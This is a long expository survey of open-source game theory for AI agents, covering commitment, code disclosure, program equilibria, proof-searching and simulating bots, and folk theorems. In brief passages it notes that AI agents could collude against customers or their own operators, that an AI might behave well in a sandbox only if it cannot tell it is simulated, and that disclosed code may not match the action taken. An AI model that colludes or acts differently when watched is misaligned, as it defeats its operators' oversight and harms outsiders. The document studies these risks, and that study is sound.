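# When commitment and code disclosure help AI agents cooperate

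## The games, and the ways agents can commit and disclose

Open-source game theory studies how agents interact strategically when they can read one another's decision procedures before acting. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, observe that game theorists have mostly had in mind human players, or organisations whose decisions are made by humans. Humans cannot give a rival an accurate copy of the process by which they will decide, but the owner of a software agent can, at least in principle, because the agent's code is that process. The owner can also start the agent and give up the power to interfere with it. Disclosing the code and giving up that power are separate acts which, alone or together, help in some interactions, have no effect in others, and lead to worse outcomes in a few.

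*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes cooperation problems as situations in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. It lists credible commitment among the capabilities that help. In one example, a car wants to cross several lanes of a busy road, and a driver would make room if the car could commit to moving along and not staying in the gap.

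Agents can fail to cooperate even when each is designed well. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) imagine two agents that each supply half of a service, which is only as good as its lower-quality half. Each agent values the quality of the whole but also gets a small bonus for supplying the lower-quality half. The bonus leads each agent to undercut the other by one step, and the only stable outcome is the lowest quality on the scale. They add that some cooperation is unwelcome. For example, customers are better off when firms' pricing algorithms compete. Collusion is cooperation at the expense of people outside the agreement, such as customers or the agents' own operators.

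### Base games and their payoffs

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The base game is the game without commitment or disclosure. A strategy is an action or a lottery over actions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it makes at least one player better off and none worse off. A player's security level is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In a two-player game, this equals the lowest payoff the opponent can hold it to, so it is also called the minimax value.

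Six base games cover most of the ground. In the tables the row player's payoff comes first.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of temptation.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The four payoffs are conventionally written T = 3 for defecting on a cooperator, R = 2 for mutual cooperation, P = 0 for mutual defection and S = −1 for cooperating with a defector. A player gets one unit more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0, their security level, although both would get 2 by cooperating. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, separates two motives for defecting, greed (T − R) and fear (P − S). Both equal 1 here, but greed alone would be enough, because a player certain of the other's cooperation would still defect. Conitzer and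 Oesterheld illustrate the game with two charitable funds that have $10,000 each. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent cleaning up its own town at 3. Each fund therefore cleans up its own town, though both would prefer that both had given to the climate.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can settle for a hare.

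| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Hare | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Greed is now negative (2 − 3 = −1), since nobody gains by deserting a partner who hunts the stag. Fear is still 1. It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt the stag, and also for both to take the hare. Hunting the stag is better only for a player who thinks the other is more likely than not to hunt it too, while taking the hare guarantees at least 1. The only obstacle to cooperation is doubt about what the other player will do.

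Chicken takes its name from two drivers heading for a collision, each hoping that the other will swerve.

| Chicken | Yield | Drive on |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Drive on | 1, −1 | −5, −5 |

In two equilibria, one driver yields and the other drives on. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other yields, so the main difficulty is settling who yields. In a third equilibrium, each drives on with probability 1/5. They then crash once in 25 encounters on average, and each has an average payoff of −0.2, which is worse than if both always yielded. A player can guarantee itself at least −1 by yielding.

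Matching pennies is here for contrast. Each player shows a coin, and the row player wins if the faces match.

| Matching pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

One player's gain is the other's loss in every cell, so no outcome is a Pareto improvement on any other and the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random with equal odds, and each gets an expected payoff of 0, which is their security level. A player whose choice the opponent can foresee loses every time. Any general claim that transparency is good for agents must also hold in this game.

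In the trust game the row player decides whether to place something in the column player's hands.

| Trust game | Honour | Abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Do not trust | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The column player does better by abusing any trust it receives. The row player foresees this and withholds trust, so both get 0, which is again the security level for each. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the game with a saver, Alice, who could hire a company's AI to manage her money but suspects that it would steal the funds. Distrust differs from the prisoner's dilemma in that only the column player is tempted to exploit the other, so only the column player needs a way to commit not to.

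In the demand game, two players each name a share of 10 units. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each player gets what it asked for; otherwise, both get 0. Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 10 is an equilibrium, however uneven the split, and so is the wasteful pair in which both players demand all 10. The security level is 0. Both players want an agreement and neither has any reason to break one, but they rank the possible agreements in opposite order. A device that removes the temptation to break an agreement therefore doesn't resolve their conflict over which one to reach.

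### Ways to commit and to disclose

A commitment is a binding restriction on one's own later actions that others can observe. An unconditional commitment fixes an action regardless of what the other player does. If the column player in the trust game gives up the option of abuse, the row player gains by trusting, and both players' payoffs rise from 0 to 1. Unconditional commitment doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who commits to cooperating earns −1 because the opponent still defects. In chicken, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to yield. Clifton warns that AI agents or their overseers may rush to bind themselves in this way before the other side does, which is known as a commitment race.

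Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a gradual variant, which they call disarmament by analogy with arms control. The players take turns deleting options, and each deletion can be verified. Each player deletes an option because doing so induces the other to continue. The sequence of deletions must give no player a reason to stop partway, and in some games no such sequence exists.

A conditional commitment binds an agent to an action that depends on what the others commit to or do. "I will cooperate if you are bound to cooperate too" exposes nobody to exploitation, which is why it can succeed in a prisoner's dilemma. Businesses have long used such commitments. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a paper on commitment devices, cites shops' promises to match competitors' prices and legal contracts in which each party is bound only if the other is too. It also reports that price-matching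 clauses can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller, which is efficient from the sellers' point of view but means their customers pay more.

An agent discloses its code when it lets the other agents read the program that will choose its action. Disclosure may be mutual or one-sided, complete or partial, and it may happen for reasons unrelated to strategy. For example, Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest that the charitable funds might run open-source systems because donors demand it, or because outsiders can then help find bugs.

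An agent may also run the other's program instead of reading it. In the version that Kovařík and colleagues analyse, the company shares part of its AI's source code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and learn what it will do. Only Alice can simulate the other player, and she must decide whether the information is worth the price. The model also assumes that the AI either does not learn that it is in a simulation or cannot react to this. Otherwise, good behaviour in the sandbox would not show how the AI will behave outside it. A follow-up paper, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), notes that a party who wants to earn trust might make its robot easier to understand or pay part of the cost of simulating it.

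Some agents may know only how similar each other's code is to their own. Developers copy software freely, so an AI agent may well meet a copy or near-copy of itself. This similarity supports an old argument for cooperating: the other agent will probably decide whatever I decide, so I should choose the action that is best if we both take it. Philosophers disagree about whether the argument is sound. Evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by the results you would expect if you learned you had taken them, favours cooperation. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, favours defection, because my choice does not cause my copy's choice.

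Contracts and mediators bring in an outside party. A contract can attach a penalty to an action. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an enforceable fine of 1.5 for defecting makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. A mediator acts for those who delegate to it. Suppose it cooperates on behalf of both players if both sign up, and defects on behalf of a lone signatory. If one player signs up, the other gets 2 by also signing up and at most 0 by staying away. Both arrangements work without anyone reading anyone's code, but the players must trust the enforcer. Dafoe and colleagues list contracts, reputation, delegation and hardware among the devices that can support a commitment.

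### Why disclosure needs commitment

Published code is no more binding than a promise if players can still replace it. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma publish programs that will cooperate with each other, read them, and remain free to install something else before the game begins. Each player still faces the original choice. A program that defects earns one unit more than a program that cooperates, whatever the other player finally runs, so both players switch to defecting and end at 0. In the trust game, the column player would show a program that honours trust, wait for the row player to hand over the money, and then swap in a program that keeps it, earning 2 instead of 1. A row player who expects this does not hand over the money.

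The stag hunt is a partial exception. If one hunter publishes a program that hunts the stag and the other believes it, neither has a reason to switch afterwards, so disclosure may be enough to calm the fear that the other will take the hare. But the code is still weak evidence, because a hunter who secretly plans to take the hare also prefers that the other hunt the stag (a payoff of 2 rather than 1) and would publish the same program.

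An agent can also act differently from its disclosed code without swapping the file. Clifton describes two robots that play a prisoner's dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can inspect the other's source code, but unless each can also verify that the code's output determines which button the other presses, the code may return "cooperate" while the robot presses "defect". Clifton calls this a credibility gap. Disclosure is therefore informative only to the extent that something ties the disclosed program to the action, such as a trusted machine that runs it, a contract that nobody can amend, or hardware that the owner cannot reach.

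Commitment in turn depends on disclosure. A driver who throws out the steering wheel gains nothing if the other driver doesn't see it, and may well crash. When an agent simply restricts its own options, the other side needs to see only that restriction. Conditional commitments require more disclosure, because each side must be able to tell whether the other's commitment meets the condition in its own. One way to do this is to read the other's program.

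### Program games and program equilibrium

A program game combines full disclosure with full commitment. Each player submits a program that takes the text of the other players' programs as input and returns an action, or a lottery over actions, in the base game. The submissions are final. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer say the model applies to AI agents, mutually transparent institutions, and commitments in general.

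Tennenholtz (2004) gave the idea its standard form in *Program Equilibrium*. The submitted programs are p = (p₁, …, pₙ), and Uᵢ(p) is player i's expected payoff in the base game when those programs run. Then p is a program equilibrium if no player i can raise Uᵢ by switching to another program p′ᵢ while the other programs stay the same. This means p is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. The people who write and submit the programs do the strategic reasoning, and ordinary game theory applies to them unchanged.

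Two programs that each begin by running the other will never finish, so Tennenholtz restricts players to a simple language without loops, in which every program halts. He also gives a very bad payoff to anyone whose program has a syntax error. He adds that the computer that runs the programs need not be the authority that carries out the chosen actions. He assumes that somebody does carry them out, but Clifton's robots could cheat at that step.

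The idea of program equilibrium is older than the term. The economist Preston McAfee had the central result in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reached it independently and learned of McAfee's work just before his own went to press. Howard credits the game theorist Ken Binmore with suggesting the study of players who wear their own programs, coded as numbers, on their foreheads. Ariel Rubinstein discussed the same construction in a 1998 book. van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further.

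### CliqueBot

All four authors arrived at essentially the same program for the prisoner's dilemma. Howard called it MIRROR, and Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, calls it IsMeBot. Its most common name is CliqueBot:

- If the other program is identical to mine, cooperate.
- Otherwise, defect.

When both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits any other program, its text differs from CliqueBot's, so the opposing CliqueBot defects. The deviating player then gets 0 if the new program defects and −1 if it cooperates. Both are less than 2, so neither player gains by deviating, and the pair is a program equilibrium in a game played only once.

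A small part of the program game shows what has changed. DefectBot always defects and CooperateBot always cooperates.

| Program game | CliqueBot | DefectBot | CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |
| DefectBot | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |
| CooperateBot | −1, 3 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Defection was the better action against every opponent in the base game, but in the program game DefectBot is no longer the best reply to every program. Against CliqueBot, a player earns 2 less by submitting DefectBot than by submitting CliqueBot. It is still an equilibrium for both players to submit DefectBot. Disclosure with commitment therefore adds a good equilibrium without removing the bad one, and somebody still has to choose between them.

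Howard argued for CliqueBot by imagining a tournament in which five copies of it and five unconditional defectors all play one another once. With the payoffs above, each defector scores 0 across its nine games, while each CliqueBot scores 8, all from its games with the other four CliqueBots. A CliqueBot loses nothing by playing a defector, and a small group of newcomers could not exploit a population of CliqueBots.

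A program that compares another text with its own needs access to its own text. It can't contain a full copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard solved this with a standard device from mathematical logic. His program consists of a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks, and it checks whether the opponent's text has that form. His working version is 37 lines of BASIC. Tennenholtz's language has a built-in operation for the comparison.

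Howard points out that the test could cover only the subroutine that handles the prisoner's dilemma, so the two programs could differ in everything else. This is his reply to the objection that two identical programs amount to a single player and so face no real dilemma. It is even possible to write two programs that cooperate with each other although neither would cooperate with a copy of itself.

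CliqueBot's weakness is that it requires the two programs' texts to match exactly. An extra space, or a comment that doesn't affect the program's behaviour, is enough to make two CliqueBots defect against each other. Critch points out that an agent written in C++ and one written in Python would never cooperate on this basis. Two companies that build their agents separately are very unlikely to write identical programs by accident. Later authors have replaced the text comparison with proofs about the other program or simulations of it, which tolerate such differences.

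Tennenholtz also extended the construction beyond the prisoner's dilemma. Each program plays its part in an agreed outcome if the texts match, and otherwise holds the deviator down to its security level. Programs of this kind can sustain, as a program equilibrium, any outcome that the players' strategies can produce and that gives everyone at least their security level. Results of this type are called folk theorems. The theorem helps in the prisoner's dilemma because it makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. It changes little in the demand game, because every division of the 10 units was already an equilibrium before disclosure and remains one.

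### Kinds of evidence

Theory can establish whether a cooperative equilibrium exists under stated assumptions, but not whether agents would reach it. Conitzer and Oesterheld concede that the program-equilibrium approach sidesteps the question of how an agent itself should learn or reason. Experiments with learning agents and language models can address that question in games whose payoffs the experimenter controls, though behavior in a two-by-two game may not carry over to agents that handle real money. Observing blockchain contracts and pricing algorithms, which do handle real money, shows how people use the commitment devices they already have. But the observer seldom knows the true payoffs and cannot easily separate the effect of disclosure from other differences between markets. Engineering tests can check the assumption beneath every program game, that the code one agent reads is the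 code that will act. If that assumption fails in practice, the equilibria built on it describe no real system. Even if it holds, we don't yet know whether agents would use code disclosure to cooperate, to threaten or to collude.

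## Theory of prisoner's dilemmas with full code disclosure

Among the six base games, binding programs that the players can read help most in the prisoner's dilemma. The players have little to bargain over, since mutual cooperation is the obvious joint aim. The only obstacle is that each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate back removes this temptation. Punishing the other player by defecting also protects the program's owner, because defecting is both the most harmful move against the other player and the safest move for oneself. In chicken, by contrast, a driver can punish the other for not yielding only by causing a crash that hurts them both.

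With the payoffs introduced earlier (2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 3 for the defector and −1 for the cooperator when only one defects), cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. If the row player cooperates with probability x and the column player independently cooperates with probability y, the row player's expected payoff is 3y − x and the column player's is 3x − y.

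The proofs below assume the rules of a program game: players disclose their true code, submissions are final, and the chosen actions are carried out. They also assume that both players know the payoffs and that every program finishes running. To make programs finish, Tennenholtz bans loops, while later authors limit the length of the proofs a program looks for or make it stop at random.

### The folk theorems

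Tennenholtz's folk theorem applies to every base game with finitely many actions. As Cooper and colleagues state it, a payoff profile can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when it is feasible (the players can produce it with independent lotteries) and gives every player at least its security level.

The proof for two players is short. If one player deviates from the agreed text, the other's program punishes it as described earlier, and the deviator gets at most its security level, which is no more than it would have got by complying. Conversely, a player can always submit a program that ignores the other's text and plays the strategy that guarantees its security level, so no equilibrium can give it less.

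In the prisoner's dilemma, the punishment is to defect. If the row player cooperates with probability x and the column player with probability y, their payoffs are 3y − x and 3x − y, and the theorem shows that any pair of probabilities for which both payoffs are at least 0 can occur in equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is one such pair. In another, the row player always cooperates and the column player cooperates with probability 1/3, which gives the row player 0 and the column player 8/3. The theorem therefore shows that mutual cooperation is possible, but it doesn't select it over the other equilibria.

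Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet (2010) proved a similar result for two-player games in *A Commitment Folk Theorem*. They had human institutions in mind, with commitments such as legal contracts and promises about prices. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, explain how the two models differ. Tennenholtz lets the programs toss coins while they run. Kalai and colleagues use deterministic devices, but let the players pick their devices at random and choose whether to make them readable. Picking at random lets the players coordinate in ways that independent lotteries do not allow. For example, each player can put a randomly chosen bit in its device, and both devices can follow one plan if the bits match and another if they differ. This works as a coin toss that both players can see and neither can bias.

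Like CliqueBot, all programs of Tennenholtz's kind punish each other if even one comment differs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to work out in advance which ones belong on it. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge instead let each program's action depend directly on the other's action, and looked for pairs of actions consistent with both programs. Barasz and colleagues object that there may be several such pairs or none. For example, if two programs copy each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent.

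### Programs that search for proofs

Barasz and colleagues propose a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Because programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, arithmetic can express statements about what a program does.

FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. This follows directly from its design as long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. The outcome is less obvious when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, which is circular, so it seems that both searches must fail.

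In fact both succeed, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "there is a proof of P". Löb's theorem states that if Peano arithmetic can prove "if □P, then P", it can prove P itself. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Each program's code guarantees that it cooperates if it finds its proof. So arithmetic can prove "if □B, then A" and "if □A, then B".
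2. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" also has a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. Arithmetic can therefore prove "if □(A and B), then A and B".
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem shows where the cooperation in step 4 comes from. Let M be the statement "A and B". A standard technique for self-reference gives a sentence Ψ that is provably equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then M". Suppose Ψ is provable. Then arithmetic also proves that Ψ is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical. Together with Ψ, this proves M. By step 3, if M is provable, then M is true. So if Ψ is provable, then M. This is equivalent to Ψ, so we have proved Ψ, and M follows. The proof avoids the regress because it refers to itself once and doesn't need an endless chain of proofs about proofs.

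FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect, so only mutual cooperation can come about through a proof that it will happen, even though mutual defection looks just as self-consistent. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who first proved it in an unpublished draft. The argument depends only on what the programs do, so two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They can also search for proofs from different axioms, as long as both sets include a common core strong enough for the argument.

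FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, so it earns 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and other copies of PrudentBot pass both tests, so PrudentBot cooperates with them.

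PrudentBot's second test uses Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. To show that FairBot defects against DefectBot, the test must show that Peano arithmetic contains no proof of the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. This requires the extra axiom because Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot also needs to test how its opponent treats a third program in order to cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that any program in their class that looks only at how its opponent treats it, and achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot, must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

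### Limits on proof length

FairBot, as defined so far, might search forever, so Critch limits the search to proofs of at most k characters. This bounded FairBot is now usually called DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Showing that two DupocBots cooperate requires a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Suppose the proof system can prove that, for every sufficiently large k, if a statement p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. Then the system can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. One proof covers all these cases, and applying it to a particular k adds only about as many characters as k has digits. For a large enough k, the whole proof therefore fits within the limit, and the two DupocBots cooperate.

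Critch proves more generally that two programs with large enough limits cooperate if each one cooperates whenever there is a sufficiently short proof that the other will cooperate. The programs don't need to have anything else in common. The permitted length of the proof grows with the length of the other program, since longer programs take longer to reason about.

Critch and colleagues show that intuition predicts the outcomes of such games poorly. Across several talks, they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what two DupocBots would do. After about five minutes of discussion, around 95 per cent wrongly guessed that the programs would defect. The reverse of DupocBot is CupodBot, "cooperate unless proof of defection". Two CupodBots defect against each other, although one would expect them to cooperate, because the same theorem now produces a proof of defection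 and each program finds it.

Another of their programs, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, even though it might seem that each would wait for the other to move first. CIMCIC also cooperates with DupocBot. Programs can still cooperate when their choices are partly random. If two versions of DupocBot each cooperate with probability q after proving that the other cooperates with probability at least q, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1 for q of at least 0.5, or q² if their coin tosses are independent.

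The size of the limit matters for simple opponents as well. A CupodBot limited to 10 characters cooperates with DefectBot and earns −1, because no proof of DefectBot's behaviour is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. When its limit is too small, DupocBot makes the opposite mistake and defects against programs that would have cooperated. It defects against any program whose code is too tangled to analyse within its limit, which Critch and colleagues regard as an advantage because it gives designers a reason to write programs that others can understand.

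Searching for a proof by trying every string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds whatever the order of the search. If two DupocBots try the known proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. This shortcut works when designers anticipate roughly which programs theirs will meet, and it gets less reliable the more the programs differ. In their 2022 paper, Critch and colleagues conjectured that two DupocBots could be built to cooperate on an ordinary computer, but left building them as an open problem.

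### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues could not determine what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. They conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, and they saw a promising but flawed argument for this from symmetry. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot gives CupodBot, so the two should take opposite actions. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects. However, the swap changes the programs but not the proof system they use. If a statement about cooperation is slightly easier to prove than the corresponding statement about defection, one program may find a proof when the other does not, and their actions need not be opposite.

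*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a proof system that treats the two actions alike. The system adds two symbols to Peano arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom stating that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which. Swapping the symbols in a valid proof then gives another valid proof of the same length. DupocBot's search therefore succeeds exactly when CupodBot's does, so the two programs must take opposite actions. Since DupocBot is unexploitable, it defects and earns 3 while CupodBot cooperates and earns −1, whatever the limit k.

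The proof was checked in Lean, software that verifies every step of a mathematical argument, so an error in the reasoning is unlikely. But the result depends on the choice of proof system, so designers could not rely on it if they gave their programs a less symmetrical one.

The same paper corrects an earlier claim by Critch and colleagues that a program called DIMCID would cooperate with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects". In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove this statement and make DIMCID defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists for any large enough limit, so DIMCID defects against every program. Three specialists misjudged a program of a few lines, which suggests that designers should not trust their intuition about longer ones.

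PrudentBot's cooperation becomes less certain once proofs have a length limit. Duclaux and colleagues study a version with the same limit for both of its tests. To cooperate with DupocBot, it must prove within k characters that DupocBot's proof search, also limited to k characters, fails against DefectBot. Nobody knows whether a proof that short exists, because the question is tied to an unsolved problem about how briefly a system can prove that it contains no short contradictions. If such a proof exists, PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot and with itself. If not, both players defect in each pairing. DupocBot cooperates with itself in either case.

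### Programs that simulate each other

A program can also find out what another will do by running it. The obvious version, "run the other program against me and copy the result", never finishes when it meets itself, because each run starts another. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixes this with a small amount of unconditional cooperation. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot (or grounded bot), works as follows:

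- With probability ε, cooperate.
- Otherwise, run the other program against this one and do what it does.

When two grounded bots meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. At each level, the program has a probability ε of cooperating outright and ending the chain. Every program further up then copies this cooperation, so both players cooperate with certainty. A chain contains (1 − ε)/ε simulated levels on average. For ε = 0.05, the average is 19, and about one chain in 170 reaches 100 levels.

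Now suppose that one player submits a program that cooperates with the grounded bot with probability q. The grounded bot cooperates with probability ε outright, and with probability (1 − ε)q after seeing cooperation in the simulation. The deviator gains 3 whenever the grounded bot cooperates and pays 1 whenever it cooperates itself, so it expects

3[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

As long as ε is below 2/3, this rises with q, and the best choice is q = 1, which pays 2. At ε = 0.05, a program that always defects earns only 0.15. Above 2/3 the grounded bot gives away so much that defecting pays more than cooperating. The choice of ε trades running time against losses to defectors:

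| ε | Average simulated levels | Grounded bot's payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 19 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −0.8 | 2.4 |

Unlike DupocBot, the grounded bot is exploitable, though only slightly when ε is small. Its advantage is that it does not need to prove anything about the other program. Cooper and colleagues point out that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, whereas running the network is easy. The calculation relies on the other program behaving the same way in a simulation as in the actual game. The model guarantees this because a program receives the same input in both cases.

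Oesterheld compares the grounded bot to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated prisoner's dilemmas that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The bot's outright cooperation corresponds to the first round, and the move it simulates corresponds to the opponent's previous move. He shows that other strategies for repeated two-player games can be turned into programs for a single game in the same way, and that the programs inherit the strategies' properties. The method works only for strategies that respond to nothing but the opponent's most recent action.

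### Three or more players

The grounded bot does not extend easily to larger groups. With three players, each program would have to simulate the other two. Each simulation would start 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is 1.9 for ε = 0.05. The number of simulations would then nearly double at each level, and the process may never end.

Simulating just one of the others, chosen at random, stops the explosion but loses information. Cooper and colleagues show this with a game in which all three players get 6 if everyone cooperates. Players 2 and 3 can each raise their own payoff to 11 by defecting. Player 1 cannot defect, but it can transfer 3 units from either of them to the other. If player 2 defects, player 1's penalty alone lowers player 2's payoff from 11 to 8, which is still more than 6. Player 3 has to defect as well to bring it down to 5. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect,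 it cannot tell whether player 2 defected first or is punishing player 3 for doing so, so it does not know which of them to penalise.

Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates every program, including itself, on the same sequence with one or more numbers removed from the start. The simulated programs therefore get lower counts, and because all the counts come from the same sequence, every branch of the simulation ends after a known number of levels. Each program can then respond to the full history of simulated play, including which program defected first. With this method, the players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than its security level. These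 are almost all the payoffs covered by Tennenholtz's folk theorem, and the programs don't have to compare their texts to reach them.

If the programs have only private random numbers, each simulates its own history, so two programs may react to different events. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation-based programs without shared randomness cannot reach every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem, and it is still unknown exactly which outcomes they can reach. Cooper and colleagues also prove a folk theorem for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. This class includes the three-player game above and the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here, so the lack of shared randomness matters mainly for other games.

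### Simulation as a repeated game

*Robust program equilibrium* draws an analogy between simulation and repetition, and *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) turns it into an exact equivalence. In the latter, the agents watch a joint simulation of their situation before acting. The simulated agents may first watch another simulation, and so on, with a fixed probability p of a further simulation at every level. No agent knows whether it is in the real interaction or a simulated one.

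The innermost simulation, in which no agent has seen earlier play, corresponds to the first round of a repeated game. The next level out is the second round, and the real interaction is the last. Agents receive payoffs only from the real interaction, which is round n with probability (1 − p)pⁿ⁻¹. An agent's expected payoff is therefore a weighted sum over rounds in which each round counts p times as much as the one before. This is the standard formula for an infinitely repeated game with discount factor p. The two games have the same equilibria, so the folk theorem for repeated games also applies to the game with simulations.

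Suppose both agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever, and each round is followed by another with probability p. Cooperating throughout is worth 2. Defecting from the start is worth 3(1 − p), because it earns 3 in the first round and 0 afterwards, so cooperation holds if p is at least 1/3. The probability of stopping is ε = 1 − p, so this is the same as the grounded bot's condition that ε be at most 2/3.

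The equivalence connects these results to repeated games, which economists have studied for decades. It also shows how a single encounter between strangers could have the incentives of a long relationship. But repeated games have many equilibria, including one in which everyone always defects, and games with code disclosure have them too.

### Differently built programs

A robust program is of limited use if it cooperates only with programs of the same design. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) finds that any two of DupocBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the grounded bot cooperate and form an equilibrium, provided that ε is at most 2/3 and PrudentBot is tolerant enough. CliqueBot does not cooperate with any of the four.

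Löb's theorem also proves that DupocBot and the grounded bot cooperate with each other. The grounded bot copies its opponent, so it is provable that if DupocBot cooperates, the grounded bot does too. DupocBot cooperates if there is a proof that the grounded bot cooperates, so such a proof would lead both bots to cooperate. The statement "the grounded bot cooperates" would therefore be true if it were provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable.

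The grounded bot sometimes cooperates even with DefectBot, so a PrudentBot that required its opponents to always defect against DefectBot would defect against the grounded bot. Oesterheld's version requires only that they defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ, where θ can be at most 1 − ε (0.95 for ε = 0.05). His proofs mostly ignore limits on proof length, so the open question about the bounded PrudentBot applies here too.

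These results mean that two companies would not have to agree on a method in advance, let alone on a program text. They would still have to agree on the default, because DupocBot exploits CupodBot even though both use the same method.

### Mutual defection is still an equilibrium

None of these programs removes the equilibrium in which both players submit DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every equilibrium of the base game in which players choose definite actions remains an equilibrium when the players submit programs. The results so far don't explain why anyone would end up at a good equilibrium instead.

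The best reply is that robust programs risk very little. Against DefectBot, DupocBot defects and earns 0, the same as DefectBot would. Against another DupocBot, it earns 2, while DefectBot would earn 0. If the opponent is sure to be one of these two programs, a player therefore loses nothing by submitting DupocBot instead of DefectBot, and gains if there is any chance that the opponent is DupocBot. The grounded bot with ε = 0.05 loses 0.05 to DefectBot, so submitting it is better than submitting DefectBot if the chance of meeting DupocBot is more than about 1 in 41. By comparison, a hunter in the stag hunt should go for the stag only if the other hunter is more likely than not to do the same.

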